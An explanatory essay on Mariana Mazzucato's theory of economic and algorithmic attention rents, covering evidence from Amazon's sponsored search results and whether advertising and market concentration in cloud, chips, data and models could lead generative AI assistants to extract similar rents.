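# Mariana Mazzucato on rent extraction and market concentration in generative AI

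## Economic rent and how platforms came to extract it

Mariana Mazzucato is an economist at University College London and the founding director of its Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. Much of her work distinguishes creating value, by producing something new or useful, from extracting it, by taking a share of what others have produced. Since 2023 she and several co-authors have applied that distinction to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have warned that its makers could extract value from their users and suppliers, as the large internet platforms do. The warning builds on an account of those platforms that she wrote with Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, and the economist Ilan Strauss. Their account depends on the idea of economic rent.

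### What counts as rent

Economic rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, earned by controlling something scarce. It does not include ordinary profit, because investors need some return to keep their money in a business and competition allows them that much. *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (O'Reilly, 2024) illustrates the difference with medicines. A patent shields a drug company from competitors and lets it charge a high price. When the patent expires, generic versions arrive and the price drops by an amount that shows the size of the rent.

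O'Reilly also quotes a different definition, by Mazzucato and the economist Josh Ryan-Collins, in which rent is the part of a reward that exceeds the recipient's contribution to creating value. Some income can count as rent under one definition but not the other. Economists can roughly estimate a competitive price by watching what happens when rivals enter. To measure a contribution to value, they first have to agree on who created what, which is much harder.

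The patent example also shows why rent can be useful. The economist Joseph Schumpeter pointed out that an innovator earns unusual profits until rivals catch up, and that the prospect of these profits, now called Schumpeterian rent, draws people into innovating. In *Mapping modern economic rents*, Mazzucato, Ryan-Collins and Gouzoulis (2023) complained that scholars had given little attention to distinguishing "good" rents of this kind from "bad" ones that feed stagnation and inequality. O'Reilly, writing alone, calls the good ones rising tide rents and the bad ones robber baron rents. He claims that the same company collects the first while its market is growing and turns to the second when growth slows. If he is right, an observer can't judge a high profit without knowing whether the company still earns it by outdoing its rivals or because others cannot bypass it.

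### From data to attention

Mazzucato applied the idea to platforms in *Preventing Digital Feudalism*, a 2019 essay for Project Syndicate that Social Europe reprinted. The title refers to a digital economy in which a few platforms collect rents from everyone who depends on them. She compared platform companies with seventeenth-century landowners and with the robber barons who profited from scarce oil, and traced the platforms' rents to the monopolisation of search and online shopping. She wrote that Google and Amazon had once brought in a wide range of suppliers, but now controlled which products users saw and put companies that did not advertise at a severe disadvantage. She did not object to size itself, and saw no reason to expect that many smaller Googles would behave better.

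Much of the essay was about data, and there Mazzucato drew on the work of Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School. In Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism, companies gather records of what people do, predict what they will do next, and sell the power to influence it. Mazzucato borrowed Zuboff's term "behavioural surplus" for the data this business relies on.

In *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, a November 2023 UCL working paper that the journal *Data and Policy* published in 2024, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato based their theory on control of a different scarce resource, users' attention. This change leaves less to prove, because Zuboff's account requires targeted persuasion to work well, while the attention account requires only that people start reading at the top of the page. Cory Doctorow, a writer and internet activist, argued in his Pluralistic post *Big Tech's "attention rents"*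 (2023) that a company that handles nine in ten searches can hide things from people without any power over their minds. If every locksmith on Google Maps is a fake referral business, users may conclude that no real locksmiths are left, and the real ones may eventually disappear.

### How the mechanism works

The argument starts from the political scientist Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so abundant information makes attention scarce. No shopper can compare a million products. Google and Amazon grew by doing the comparing for users, with signals such as links between sites, clicks, prices, reviews and past purchases. O'Reilly counts the large profits they earned while they did this well among the good rents.

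Users learn to trust a ranking after years of good results. They click near the top and seldom check further down, which is sensible as long as the best results are at the top.

Growth then slowed. O'Reilly dates this in the United States using the share of adults online, which rose from about 60% in 2000 to nearly 80% in 2011 and levelled off at 83% in 2013 and 2014. The companies' share prices were based on expectations of rapid growth, so with few new users left to gain, the companies sought more revenue from existing users.

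A platform earns algorithmic attention rent when it profits from showing users something worse than the best it could show. The easiest way to do this is to change what appears in the most prominent positions, because users keep clicking where they always have. A shop or search engine fills those positions with advertisements, while a social network fills them with content that keeps people scrolling and seeing more advertisements.

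The platform turns this into money through the sellers. A product that once reached the top on its merits now sits below the advertisements, and its maker has to pay to regain the position. The money the platform collects this way from sellers and advertisers is the pecuniary rent. O'Reilly describes the seller's choice as "pay us, or you'll effectively disappear from search." Sellers pass some of the cost on to shoppers. If a $20 kettle is the best match for a search, but the platform gives the top place to a $23 kettle whose maker pays for every click, a hurried shopper who buys the first result spends $3 more and perhaps gets a worse kettle. If the maker of the $20 kettle then starts paying for clicks too, its price may also rise, and careful shoppers would pay more as well.

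*Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* (Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, 2024) argues that platforms can keep extracting rents even though users can leave with one click, because users depend on the platform's algorithm to learn what is on offer and have nothing to compare its results with. Traditional economists would expect dissatisfied users to leave, but that assumes users are well informed and can search with almost no effort. The paper's argument is convincing for one-off purchases but weaker for things people buy every month, because they have a chance to notice poor results. O'Reilly himself thinks users will notice eventually. He cites the decline of IBM's and Microsoft's monopolies and expects Amazon to go the same way unless it "dials back the rents". On his account, competition also wears down robber baron rents, but more slowly and after more damage.

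### Measuring the gap

To judge whether a platform's results are worse than they should be, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato compare them with its organic results, which the platform ranks by its own judgement of relevance and quality, without payment. They treat the best organic result as what the platform really judges to be the best answer, and measure the rent as the gap between that result and what the platform actually shows. One version of the measure counts how many places an advertised product has risen above its organic rank.

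This measure has two advantages. Outsiders need not decide which kettle is best, because the company has already ranked them. It also works for services that are free to the user, where an investigator who looks only for higher prices will find nothing. However, the measure depends on the quality of the organic ranking. If a platform lets that ranking get worse too, or tilts it towards its own brands, users are worse off while the measured gap stays the same or even shrinks. Social feeds are harder still to measure, because the platform's own ranking promotes the addictive material. The closest substitute for an unbiased ranking there is a plain feed of the accounts a user has chosen to follow.

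Doctorow calls the wider process enshittification, in which a platform gets worse for its users, then for its business customers, as it takes more for itself. NPR's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025) sets out his three stages. The platform first treats users well, to gain scale and lock them in. Next it courts business customers at the users' expense. Once both groups find it hard to leave, it takes more from the business customers too, and the users fare even worse. His account covers lock-in, weak regulation, Uber drivers' pay and the price of car repairs. Doctorow welcomed the attention-rents paper for precisely defining one form of the rent-seeking he had in mind. The paper adds a measurable quantity, which its authors and a fourth colleague went on to measure on Amazon.

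### The Amazon study

In *Behind the Clicks*, Rock, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2023) identified the three most-clicked products in each of more than 2,000 product searches on Amazon Marketplace. They recorded each product's price, quality, relevance and position on the screen, and estimated how strongly each of these factors was associated with more clicks.

Listings in more prominent places drew more clicks, even when the product cost more or had worse ratings. The most-clicked sponsored products cost on average 17% more than their organic counterparts, and Amazon's own algorithms ranked them 33% lower. The working paper found that within the first five results, typically four of them advertisements, neither a higher price nor lower relevance significantly deterred users. It concluded that shoppers "satisfice", meaning they settle for something acceptable near the top and stop looking.

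*Behind the Clicks* (2024) used milder wording in its journal version, published in *Information Economics and Policy*, than in the working paper. The working paper had found no significant effect of price and relevance in the top positions, while the journal version said shoppers were less sensitive to them there. Across the whole page, both relevance and prominence strongly predicted clicks. These findings describe shoppers as inattentive, but not as helpless.

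The findings are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. Amazon's ranking has long favoured products with high click rates, so some products are at the top because people click on them. The 17% figure compares popular advertisements with popular organic products, and a more expensive product may be better. Clicks also don't show whether people bought the products.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024), an audit of 4,800 searches in four countries, found that the top sponsored results were mostly more expensive and lower in quality than the top organic ones. In *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, Yu (2024) collected the first page of results for over a million searches in 2022 and found that top sponsored products were 16% more expensive. Yu also tracked how products' sales changed with their daily organic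 rank, which is better evidence that position itself drives sales.

O'Reilly gives the popular figure that a typical page of Amazon results holds 16 advertisements and four organic results, but Marketplace Pulse, the research firm he quotes, counted only the first twenty products a shopper sees. Yu found about 12 sponsored places among 60 in the standard grid, leaving out the extra rows of picks that Amazon inserts. Both counts show advertisements at the top of the page, where placement matters most for clicks, and in Yu's grid the first four places are usually advertisements.

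### Amazon's reply

Amazon has apparently not answered the study, but it has responded to similar charges in statements to journalists and regulators. When Doctorow's book came out, a spokesperson told NPR that the book's whole theory about Amazon was "incorrect" and that the value the company offers customers had only improved. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly and quoted senior executives' guidance that considerations such as search relevance should not constrain advertising. Amazon told Fortune (2023) that this account was "grossly misleading and taken out of context".

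The most substantial defence is Amazon's 2026 statement answering a later FTC case. Amazon says its early organic ranking favoured products with many reviews and clicks so heavily that newer and sometimes better ones could not surface. In its example, a search for phone cables returned cables that had sold well for years, while advertising showed shoppers portable charging banks. Amazon also says that it gives relevance more weight than money, and that about 92% of the advertisements it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid.

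If the organic ranking is biased towards established products, the best organic result is not the best one available, and part of the measured gap is no loss to anyone. Yu's data partly support Amazon's argument. Advertising did give less established products more visibility, and organic rank was only a moderate guide to what shoppers valued. But in similar positions, shoppers still valued sponsored products less, on average, than organic ones. Consumers' Checkbook, a consumer group that ran its own investigation, conceded that the advertisements it saw nearly always fitted the search, though a relevant product can still be a poor buy.

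### What sellers pay

A second dispute is about whether sellers have a choice. Doctorow cites an estimate that Amazon takes 45 to 51 cents of every dollar a seller earns on the platform. Amazon told NPR that this figure mixes required selling fees, which are 15% or less in most categories, with services such as advertising and delivery that sellers choose to buy. The theory contests whether advertising is optional in practice. If advertisements fill the places where people click, a seller who doesn't advertise loses sales that the product would once have made without advertising.

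The newest evidence on this comes from the suit that the FTC and 22 states filed on 31 August 2026. Amazon auctions its sponsored places, and for years it told advertisers that the winner paid one cent more than the next highest bid. The complaint alleges that from 2019 Amazon secretly added a "soft reserve price". If the sellers of two equally relevant products bid $3.00 and $1.50 for a click, the winner pays about $1.50 under the advertised rule. With a soft reserve, by Amazon's own description of the system, the winner pays $2.60 if the reserve is $2.60, and the full $3.00 if it is $3.20. The FTC alleges that advertisers paid their own bid between 30% and 40% of the time in 2021 and about 80% of the time in 2024. Axios' *FTC, 22 states sue Amazon over deceptive advertising practices* (2026) puts the alleged proceeds at over $20 billion.

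Amazon calls the suit "misguided". It says that reserve prices are common in the industry, that advertisers never pay more than they bid, and that the average cost of a click stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024 while more clicks led to sales. Yet it reports that average winning bids fell by half over the same years. If bids halved and the price per click held steady, the price must have moved much closer to the bid, which is what the FTC describes. A flat price can still include a rent, because the test is what the price would have been under competition. The complaint quotes an Amazon employee saying that the surcharges bring in prices "beyond what [can] be achieved through advertiser competition". If a court accepts the quotation at face value, the surcharges come close to the textbook definition of economic rent.

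The two sides also disagree about who bears the cost. The FTC's chairman says that advertisers largely passed it on to consumers; Amazon replies that the agency assumed in its own damages model that they passed on nothing. Yu's estimates suggest that advertisers pass on some of it. Sponsored products often cost less to supply than organic ones, but the cost of advertising cancels out that advantage.

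### Amazon's total return

None of this establishes that Amazon as a whole earns more than a normal return. Its advertising revenue grew from less than $3 billion in 2016 to $47 billion in 2023, but that revenue is not necessarily rent, since some of it may pay for cheap delivery or low commissions. Finding out would require comparing the company's combined return from advertising, commissions, delivery and Prime memberships with what a retailer under competition would earn on the same capital. Rock and colleagues studied results pages, which don't contain that information. The published accounts help little because they combine search advertising with video commercials, and Amazon declined to separate the figures for Consumers' Checkbook.

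Yu simulated Amazon without sponsored results. When the commission on sales was held fixed, consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay) rose by 12.6% and sellers' profits rose by 14.1%. When Amazon could reset its commission, it raised it by 4.7 percentage points, which left consumers 4.3% and sellers 8.4% worse off than they are now. Consumers still gained in nearly 40% of markets, and the number of advertisements that served them best was lower than the number Amazon shows.

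Yu's model assumes that shoppers, though they look at only part of the page, correctly judge what they see. Mazzucato and her co-authors would dispute this assumption, because the shoppers in *Behind the Clicks* trust the platform's judgment instead. Yu reports that the results hold when the assumption is partly relaxed. Even as it stands, the model does not rule out that Amazon collects rent. A company that can profitably raise its commission by almost five percentage points has power over its sellers however it charges them, and the gap on the results page captures only one way of charging.

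## Whether AI assistants will decay as platforms did

### How the warning developed

O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato raised this question at the end of *Algorithmic Attention Rents* in 2023. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give users an answer instead of the ranked list a search engine gives. They did not yet carry advertising, but they depended on the same trust as search engines, because most people accept a chatbot's answer as they accept the top search results.

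*The Algorithm and Its Discontents* (Mazzucato and Strauss, February 2024), an essay for Project Syndicate, is mainly about Facebook and Instagram. It describes AI as a technology that was already making recommendation feeds more addictive.

Two months later, O'Reilly, Strauss, Mazzucato and Rock made the argument about AI itself in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (2024). They began with David Collingridge's thesis that nobody can reliably predict the harms of a new technology, but they argued that one class of risk is "generally knowable in advance", namely that a company may profit from its AI model in ways that conflict with society's interests. To anticipate that risk, a regulator needs to know who pays the company and for what, but doesn't need to forecast the models' capabilities. They compared the leading AI companies with the big platforms in their innovative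 years, when the platforms' rents were Schumpeterian and justified, and did not accuse AI companies of already extracting rents.

In a statement printed with that article, Amazon said that the study of its search results "misrepresents and overstates the limited data it uses".

A year later, in *Resisting Digital Feudalism*, Mazzucato (2025) wrote that AI systems "could follow the same extractive path". She listed things they might make people pay for: essential information, data privacy, online safety, freedom from advertising, and a small business's basic listing in search results. She argued that governments should act while companies are still working out how to make money from AI. An opinion article from VUB, a university in Brussels, goes further and calls the next stage of enshittification "inevitable" unless AI companies start charging what their services really cost.

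Mazzucato's list is broader than the theory of attention rents. A business that pays to appear in an answer is in the same position as a seller who pays for a place on Amazon's results page. But a company can charge openly for privacy or an ad-free service without showing anyone a worse result.

AI assistants can decay as platforms did only if users rely on answers they cannot check and rivals struggle to win those users away. The company must also be under pressure to earn more, because growth is slowing or investors are impatient, and it must be able to earn more by making the service worse. There was little evidence on these conditions when Mazzucato and her co-authors first made the argument, but there is more now that advertising has arrived in assistants.

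### Advertising in assistants by late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The month before, it had promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would be separate and clearly labelled and would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that users could always pay for a version without advertisements.

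According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI chooses the ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. It keeps ads away from subjects such as health and politics. Users on the free plan can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

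On 31 August the company announced, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), that tens of thousands of advertisers were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By early December its chief financial officer put the rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure scales up revenue from the days around Cyber Monday to a full year, so it may not last.

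Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Digital Matters' *Ads in AI Answers* (2026) also lists ads in Bing's AI Mode and in ChatGPT, where they appear while users wait for it to make an image. Adegbola's *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (2026) reports that Google plans to put ads in its own chatbot next, and to use what people say in conversation to work out when they want to buy something.

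KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) reports that advertisements appear for about 29% of commercial queries in AI Mode and 26% in ChatGPT.

A company can also earn a commission on sales made through its assistant. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each one and said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed.

### Answers that users cannot check

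An Amazon shopper who distrusts the advertisements can scroll past them to the organic results, but a chatbot user sees only what the chatbot mentions. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that labelling the advertisements doesn't solve this, because users have no access to the model's training and so cannot tell whether the company has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product.

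How much people depend on a chatbot's answer varies with the question. A programmer can run the code it writes and see whether it works, but someone who asks which kettle will last ten years won't find out until much later, if ever. Advertisers most want to appear in shopping advice, which is hard to check.

Links to sources probably help users less when they lead back to the assistant's owner. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes an AI Mode answer about golf shoes whose source cards led to Google's own product database instead of to shops or reviewers. Users can also ask a second assistant the same question for free. This is a better check than most Amazon shoppers make, but it reveals little if both companies sell advertising to the same brands.

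### How easily users can leave

People who left Facebook lost touch with friends, and sellers who left Amazon lost their customers. People who switch chatbots lose much less, and OpenAI has acted as though it knows this. PPC Land reports in *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* that on 2 December 2025 the company issued an internal "code red", which directed its resources to improving ChatGPT and postponed advertising. Defenders of competition would predict that response, but the first advertisements still appeared ten weeks later.

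Rivals can also try to win users by avoiding advertising. Yang (2026) reports in DoNews that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built its first Super Bowl campaign around mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT.

Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato argued that Amazon's users have nothing to compare its results with. This explanation is less convincing for chatbots, since anyone can compare two of them in a minute. Past conversations are a better reason to expect lock-in. An assistant that remembers years of them can tailor its answers in ways a new one cannot, and OpenAI uses the same history to select advertisements. The companies are also trying to form users' habits early. According to the VUB article, OpenAI and Google have offered their chatbots free to American universities.

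So far, users seem easier to win away from AI assistants than they were from the older platforms. But switching only protects them if they have a better alternative, and Google and Microsoft already put advertisements in their AI answers.

### Where the pressure comes from

In O'Reilly's history of the platforms, companies began to squeeze their users when they ran out of new ones. OpenAI started selling advertisements while it was still growing, and by August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. The pressure on OpenAI came instead from its losses and its valuation. The VUB article reports that the company lost $5 billion in 2024 and expected to lose $44 billion in total before making a profit in 2029. Yang reports that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public and has to justify a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI itself says that it sells advertisements to help pay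 for its free and low-priced plans.

If that explanation is right, much of the advertising money is not economic rent. A company that spends more on its free users than it earns from them does not earn more than a competitive return, even if it overcharges some advertisers. The VUB article treats the losses as an investment in a future monopoly, which would put the rents some years away. That is possible, but it cannot be inferred from the losses alone, because a company in a fiercely competitive market would lose money too.

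Google fits the original story better. On 28 October 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that the growth of AI Mode had held back search revenue because of "the lower monetization we were seeing". Search revenue still rose 12%, to $63.35 billion. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the next day, erasing nearly $500 billion in value, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*. Alphabet also missed earnings forecasts, reporting $2.12 per share when analysts had expected about $3.01, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes the drop in profit largely to losses on investments.

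Alphabet said it would respond by bringing advertisements in AI Mode "to more users and more queries". Rijo adds that advertisers cannot opt out of AI Mode separately. Google was under the kind of pressure Mazzucato and her co-authors described. People were using AI Mode more and more, but it earned less from each query than the old product did, and shareholders had just shown their disapproval.

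### Whether a worse assistant earns more

More advertising does not have to make answers worse. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, and even at its Cyber Monday rate, advertising would bring in less than a tenth of that. The rest comes from subscribers, business customers and developers who pay by use, all of whom can switch to other providers. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's recommendations and people found out, it would put at risk far more revenue than advertising brings in.

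That is a good argument for 2026, but it depends on advertising staying small, and at Amazon it grew. Paying customers also mainly protect themselves, because OpenAI could keep the answers on its expensive plans clean and let those on the free plan get worse.

None of the three essays from 2024 and 2025 discusses subscriptions, though Mazzucato's list of possible charges includes freedom from advertising. ChatGPT users can now avoid advertisements by paying or by accepting fewer daily messages, although Go subscribers pay $8 a month and still see them. Whether this is extraction depends on costs, because answering questions is expensive and a plan without advertising has to cover that expense some other way. The charge would start to look like a rent if OpenAI made the free plan worse than it needed to be to push people into paying.

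Mazzucato and Strauss themselves give a reason to doubt that decay is good business. They blame much of it on A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a service to two groups of users and keeps whichever does better. Suppose a social network tests a feed with more advertisements for two weeks. Revenue rises and hardly anyone leaves, so the company adopts the new feed. The test doesn't measure the loss of people who would have joined next year but won't because they have heard that the feed is full of advertisements. In 2020, a team at Meta found that sending fewer intrusive notifications improved both satisfaction and use of the app over a year, although the short-term results had suggested the opposite.

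If they are right, a patient company would keep its assistant honest out of self-interest, and decay is a risk mainly where managers consider only the next set of results. A company about to go public may find it hard to be patient.

OpenAI's published evidence is short-term as well. On 26 March 2026, less than seven weeks into the test, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few users dismissed the advertisements. It cited these results as grounds for expanding to more countries, but it did not say what the metrics were and published no measure of the quality of the answers. Steady trust would not show that quality had held up, because attention rents depend on users continuing to trust a service after its quality has fallen.

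### Measuring the gap without a list

Researchers could compare the results Amazon showed with its own organic ranking. Suppose someone asks an assistant which kettle to buy, and the best match costs $20, but the maker of a $23 kettle pays for promotion. If the assistant recommends the $20 kettle and shows the other underneath as a labelled advertisement, researchers can still make the comparison by treating the answer as the organic result, and the price gap is $3. KampaignLab has published a rough figure of this kind, finding that 88% of advertisers were not cited in the answer beside their advertisement. Answers and advertisements therefore usually point to different companies, though the figure doesn't measure whether the advertised products are worse.

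If the payment, or the prospect of a commission, changed the answer, the assistant would recommend the $23 kettle, give sensible reasons and never mention the cheaper one. An investigator would have nothing to compare the answer with, because no list of organic results appears beside it.

The golf shoe query falls between these cases. In screenshots that the search consultant Glenn Gabe posted in November 2026, the visible part of Google's answer described a shoe but recommended nothing, and asked about sizes, widths and the ground the user played on. Four sponsored shoes appeared directly below, under a heading written in the assistant's voice that offered them as options from local retailers. Only two showed a location. The questions may have been what a good salesperson would ask, but a shopper who didn't want to answer them had four paid products to click on and no unpaid recommendation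 to compare them with.

The same assistant without advertising could replace the organic list. Because a chatbot's answers vary, researchers could ask the kettle question several hundred times on free accounts and on paid ones. If the $23 kettle came up in 30% of the free answers and 20% of the paid ones, they would have reason to suspect that money was affecting the advice. But paid plans may run on better models, and a company that slanted the answers on every plan would show no gap.

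Researchers could get around both problems by recording the answers before and after the kettle's maker starts to advertise, and checking whether the assistant recommends its kettle more often, relative to kettles from makers that don't advertise. But a maker may start advertising just as it launches a better kettle, which could also explain the rise. OpenAI or Google could run a cleaner test by choosing at random which advertisers' payments can affect the answers, though outsiders would have to trust the company's account of the result.

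Another approach is to judge an assistant's advice against independent product tests. Mazzucato and Strauss have suggested that public bodies use AI to evaluate algorithms' output, particularly advertising, which would make such checks cheaper. But this approach requires someone to decide which product is best, a judgment the Amazon measure avoided.

*Push and Pull* (2024) instead proposes measuring control, meaning how far a platform lets people pull the information they want into their own attention and how far it lets others push information at them. The four golf shoes would count as a push, whatever their quality. The paper also points out that generative models can let users avoid embedded advertising altogether, for example when an assistant reads a cluttered web page and reports only what its user asked for. They could therefore reduce the attention rents that older platforms collect,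 as long as the assistant's maker does not start collecting them. But a measure of control would miss the worst version of the kettle example, in which the user asked for a recommendation and got one that the maker of the $23 kettle had paid for.

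## Who controls compute, data, models and distribution

An AI service needs computing power, data to train on, a model and a way to reach users. Mazzucato and her co-authors argue that a few large companies control much of this supply chain and could therefore collect rents from everyone who depends on it.

### Concentration is not rent

A market is concentrated when few firms supply it. Those firms don't necessarily earn more than a competitive return, since two companies with near-identical products can undercut each other until neither does. Rent can also exist without concentration, as when thousands of small landlords in a crowded city all collect it because land is scarce. Market shares show where firms might be earning rent, but confirming it requires data on prices, costs and profits.

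### Cloud computing

In February 2025, Mazzucato argued in *Resisting Digital Feudalism* that even if AI cost nothing to build, it would still have to run on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. That month, she and Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, called cloud computing power the main bottleneck in AI development. In *Governing AI for the public interest*, an essay for Project Syndicate, they put the three companies' share of the cloud market at 67%.

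That figure now looks too high. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), the three held 62% in the third quarter of 2024 and 63% a year later. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that they were down to 61% by the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* still printed the higher figure, beside individual shares that add up to only 63%.

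The three companies' loss of two points of market share in a year barely weakened their position. The market grew by 55% over that year, so their combined quarterly revenue rose from about $67 billion to $102 billion. The newcomers are still small. SpaceX, which has bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has 3% of the market, while Anthropic and CoreWeave have 2% each. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit. But the big three compete with each other, and over the same year Amazon lost three points while Google gained three.

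These shares cover all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary websites and company databases, so they are only a rough guide to who controls computing for AI.

### Chips

The chip market is more concentrated than the cloud. In the working paper *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), published in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025, the economist Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra cite an estimate that in early 2024 Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models. The estimate excludes other kinds of chip, such as those Google designs for its own AI. Amazon and Microsoft were also developing their own chips.

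Mazzucato saw a possible way around this dependence in DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model appeared to match leading ones with far less computing power and energy. US technology shares fell in January 2025 when investors took notice. She said it was too early to tell whether such efficiency could break the cloud companies' "stranglehold".

Nearly two years later there is little sign of it. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and cloud spending is growing faster than before. Her point about free models suggests one reason. DeepSeek made a model cheaper to build, but somebody still has to run it every time a user asks a question, and cheaper models may lead people to ask more. The cloud companies would lose their hold if people could run good enough models on their own computers. Some developers already make small models for laptops and phones.

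### Data

Mazzucato objects that developers take data without paying for it. In *Governments must shape AI's future development for the common good*, Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone (2024), a doctoral student at her institute, criticised the "unfettered use of copyrighted text, audio and images" to train models. They predicted that developers would centralise value in their own services, leaving less for the artists they rely on. Mazzucato and Valletti added that AI companies enjoy a windfall from the digital commons, meaning the open internet.

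Whether the windfall is a rent depends on the definition of rent. If every developer can train on the same million illustrations for free and the developers compete hard, they pass the saving on to users through lower prices, and none of them earns more than a competitive return. The illustrators may still lose commissions to the models, but the gain goes to users.

Mazzucato and Ryan-Collins define rent by comparing a reward with the recipient's contribution to value, so a developer could be collecting a rent even if it makes no excess profits. But removing one illustrator's work would barely change the model, while removing everyone's would ruin it, so an illustrator's contribution looks negligible or enormous depending on how it is measured. The illustrators' complaint is therefore mainly about who created the value and deserves a share of it, and it can be fair even if no developer makes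 excess profits.

Data can produce rents in the ordinary sense once it becomes scarce. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect web pages. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft of their paper, warns that late entrants are running out of free material while Google, Microsoft and Meta hold huge private collections. Google has YouTube, and Meta has Facebook and Instagram. Publishers who block AI companies may protect their own work, but they also make those private collections more valuable. Developers can generate artificial training data instead, but this takes more computing power, which increases their dependence on chips and the cloud.

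### Why scale favours a few developers

Korinek and Vipra explain how the market for models could end up with very few suppliers. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model and a smaller one to adapt it to each use, but each answer then costs comparatively little. If training costs $1 billion, a company with ten million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a rival with one million has to recover $1,000. A single model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, which spreads the training cost across many markets.

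Spending on computing power for the leading models has roughly tripled every year. If it keeps growing faster than revenue, the market will support fewer and fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop in which the company with the best model uses it to build the next one sooner. Anthropic seems to agree. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company claimed in its share prospectus that it would lose to rivals if it did not close this loop.

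Korinek and Vipra worry that AI will repeat the history of the platforms, where many companies entered and lost money for years until a shake-out left a few that could charge monopoly prices. They also point out that ChatGPT users, unlike users of those platforms, gain little when someone else signs up. Users' habits and the training data from their conversations still favour the leader, but less strongly than Facebook's network did.

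### Rivalry between developers

So far developers have competed fiercely. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra wrote that if competition stayed this fierce, there would be little reason to worry about concentration.

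Competition between model developers was still fierce in late 2026. On 28 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Artificial Analysis then found that another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, performed about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at roughly half the cost per task. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind.

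Customers respond to differences in model quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company and attributes partly to the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's.

The same three companies keep holding the top places, though their order changes. Korinek and Vipra saw xAI's rise into the top three within 17 months of its founding as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. The spending required has grown every year since, so today's competition does not guarantee that new companies can enter.

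### Public expertise

In *Resisting Digital Feudalism*, Mazzucato also asked what would happen when most technical knowledge was concentrated in "just five private companies", which she did not name. She argued that technology companies were using excessive rents to hire people away from the public institutions whose research had made the companies' success possible, and that governments had already lost expertise through decades of outsourcing to consultants. A regulator without its own experts would have to rely on a company's account of its own model.

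Korinek and Vipra report that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. This supports Mazzucato's concern about where the knowledge is going, but it is weaker evidence that rents are the cause. Researchers also go to industry for the computing power they need to build leading models. And while Google can pay high salaries out of search profits, OpenAI pays them largely with investors' money.

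Governments can also win some of these people back. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2026) describe the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, as one of the most significant groups of AI experts outside industry. The government assembled it in less than two years. But Shearer and Davies share much of Mazzucato's analysis of corporate power, and they warn that by testing the big developers' models the institute could end up giving those companies free services and publicity.

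### Distribution

A developer also has to reach users, which gives the older technology companies an advantage. Google can put its AI into its search engine, Gmail and Android phones, Microsoft can put its own into Office, and Apple decides what comes with an iPhone. By 2024, Google and Microsoft had added generative AI to their office software. Office workers can then use an assistant in a program they keep open all day, while a rival has to persuade their employer to buy a separate product. Mazzucato and Valletti warned that AI could further entrench the dominant platforms, and adding it to widely used products is one way that could happen.

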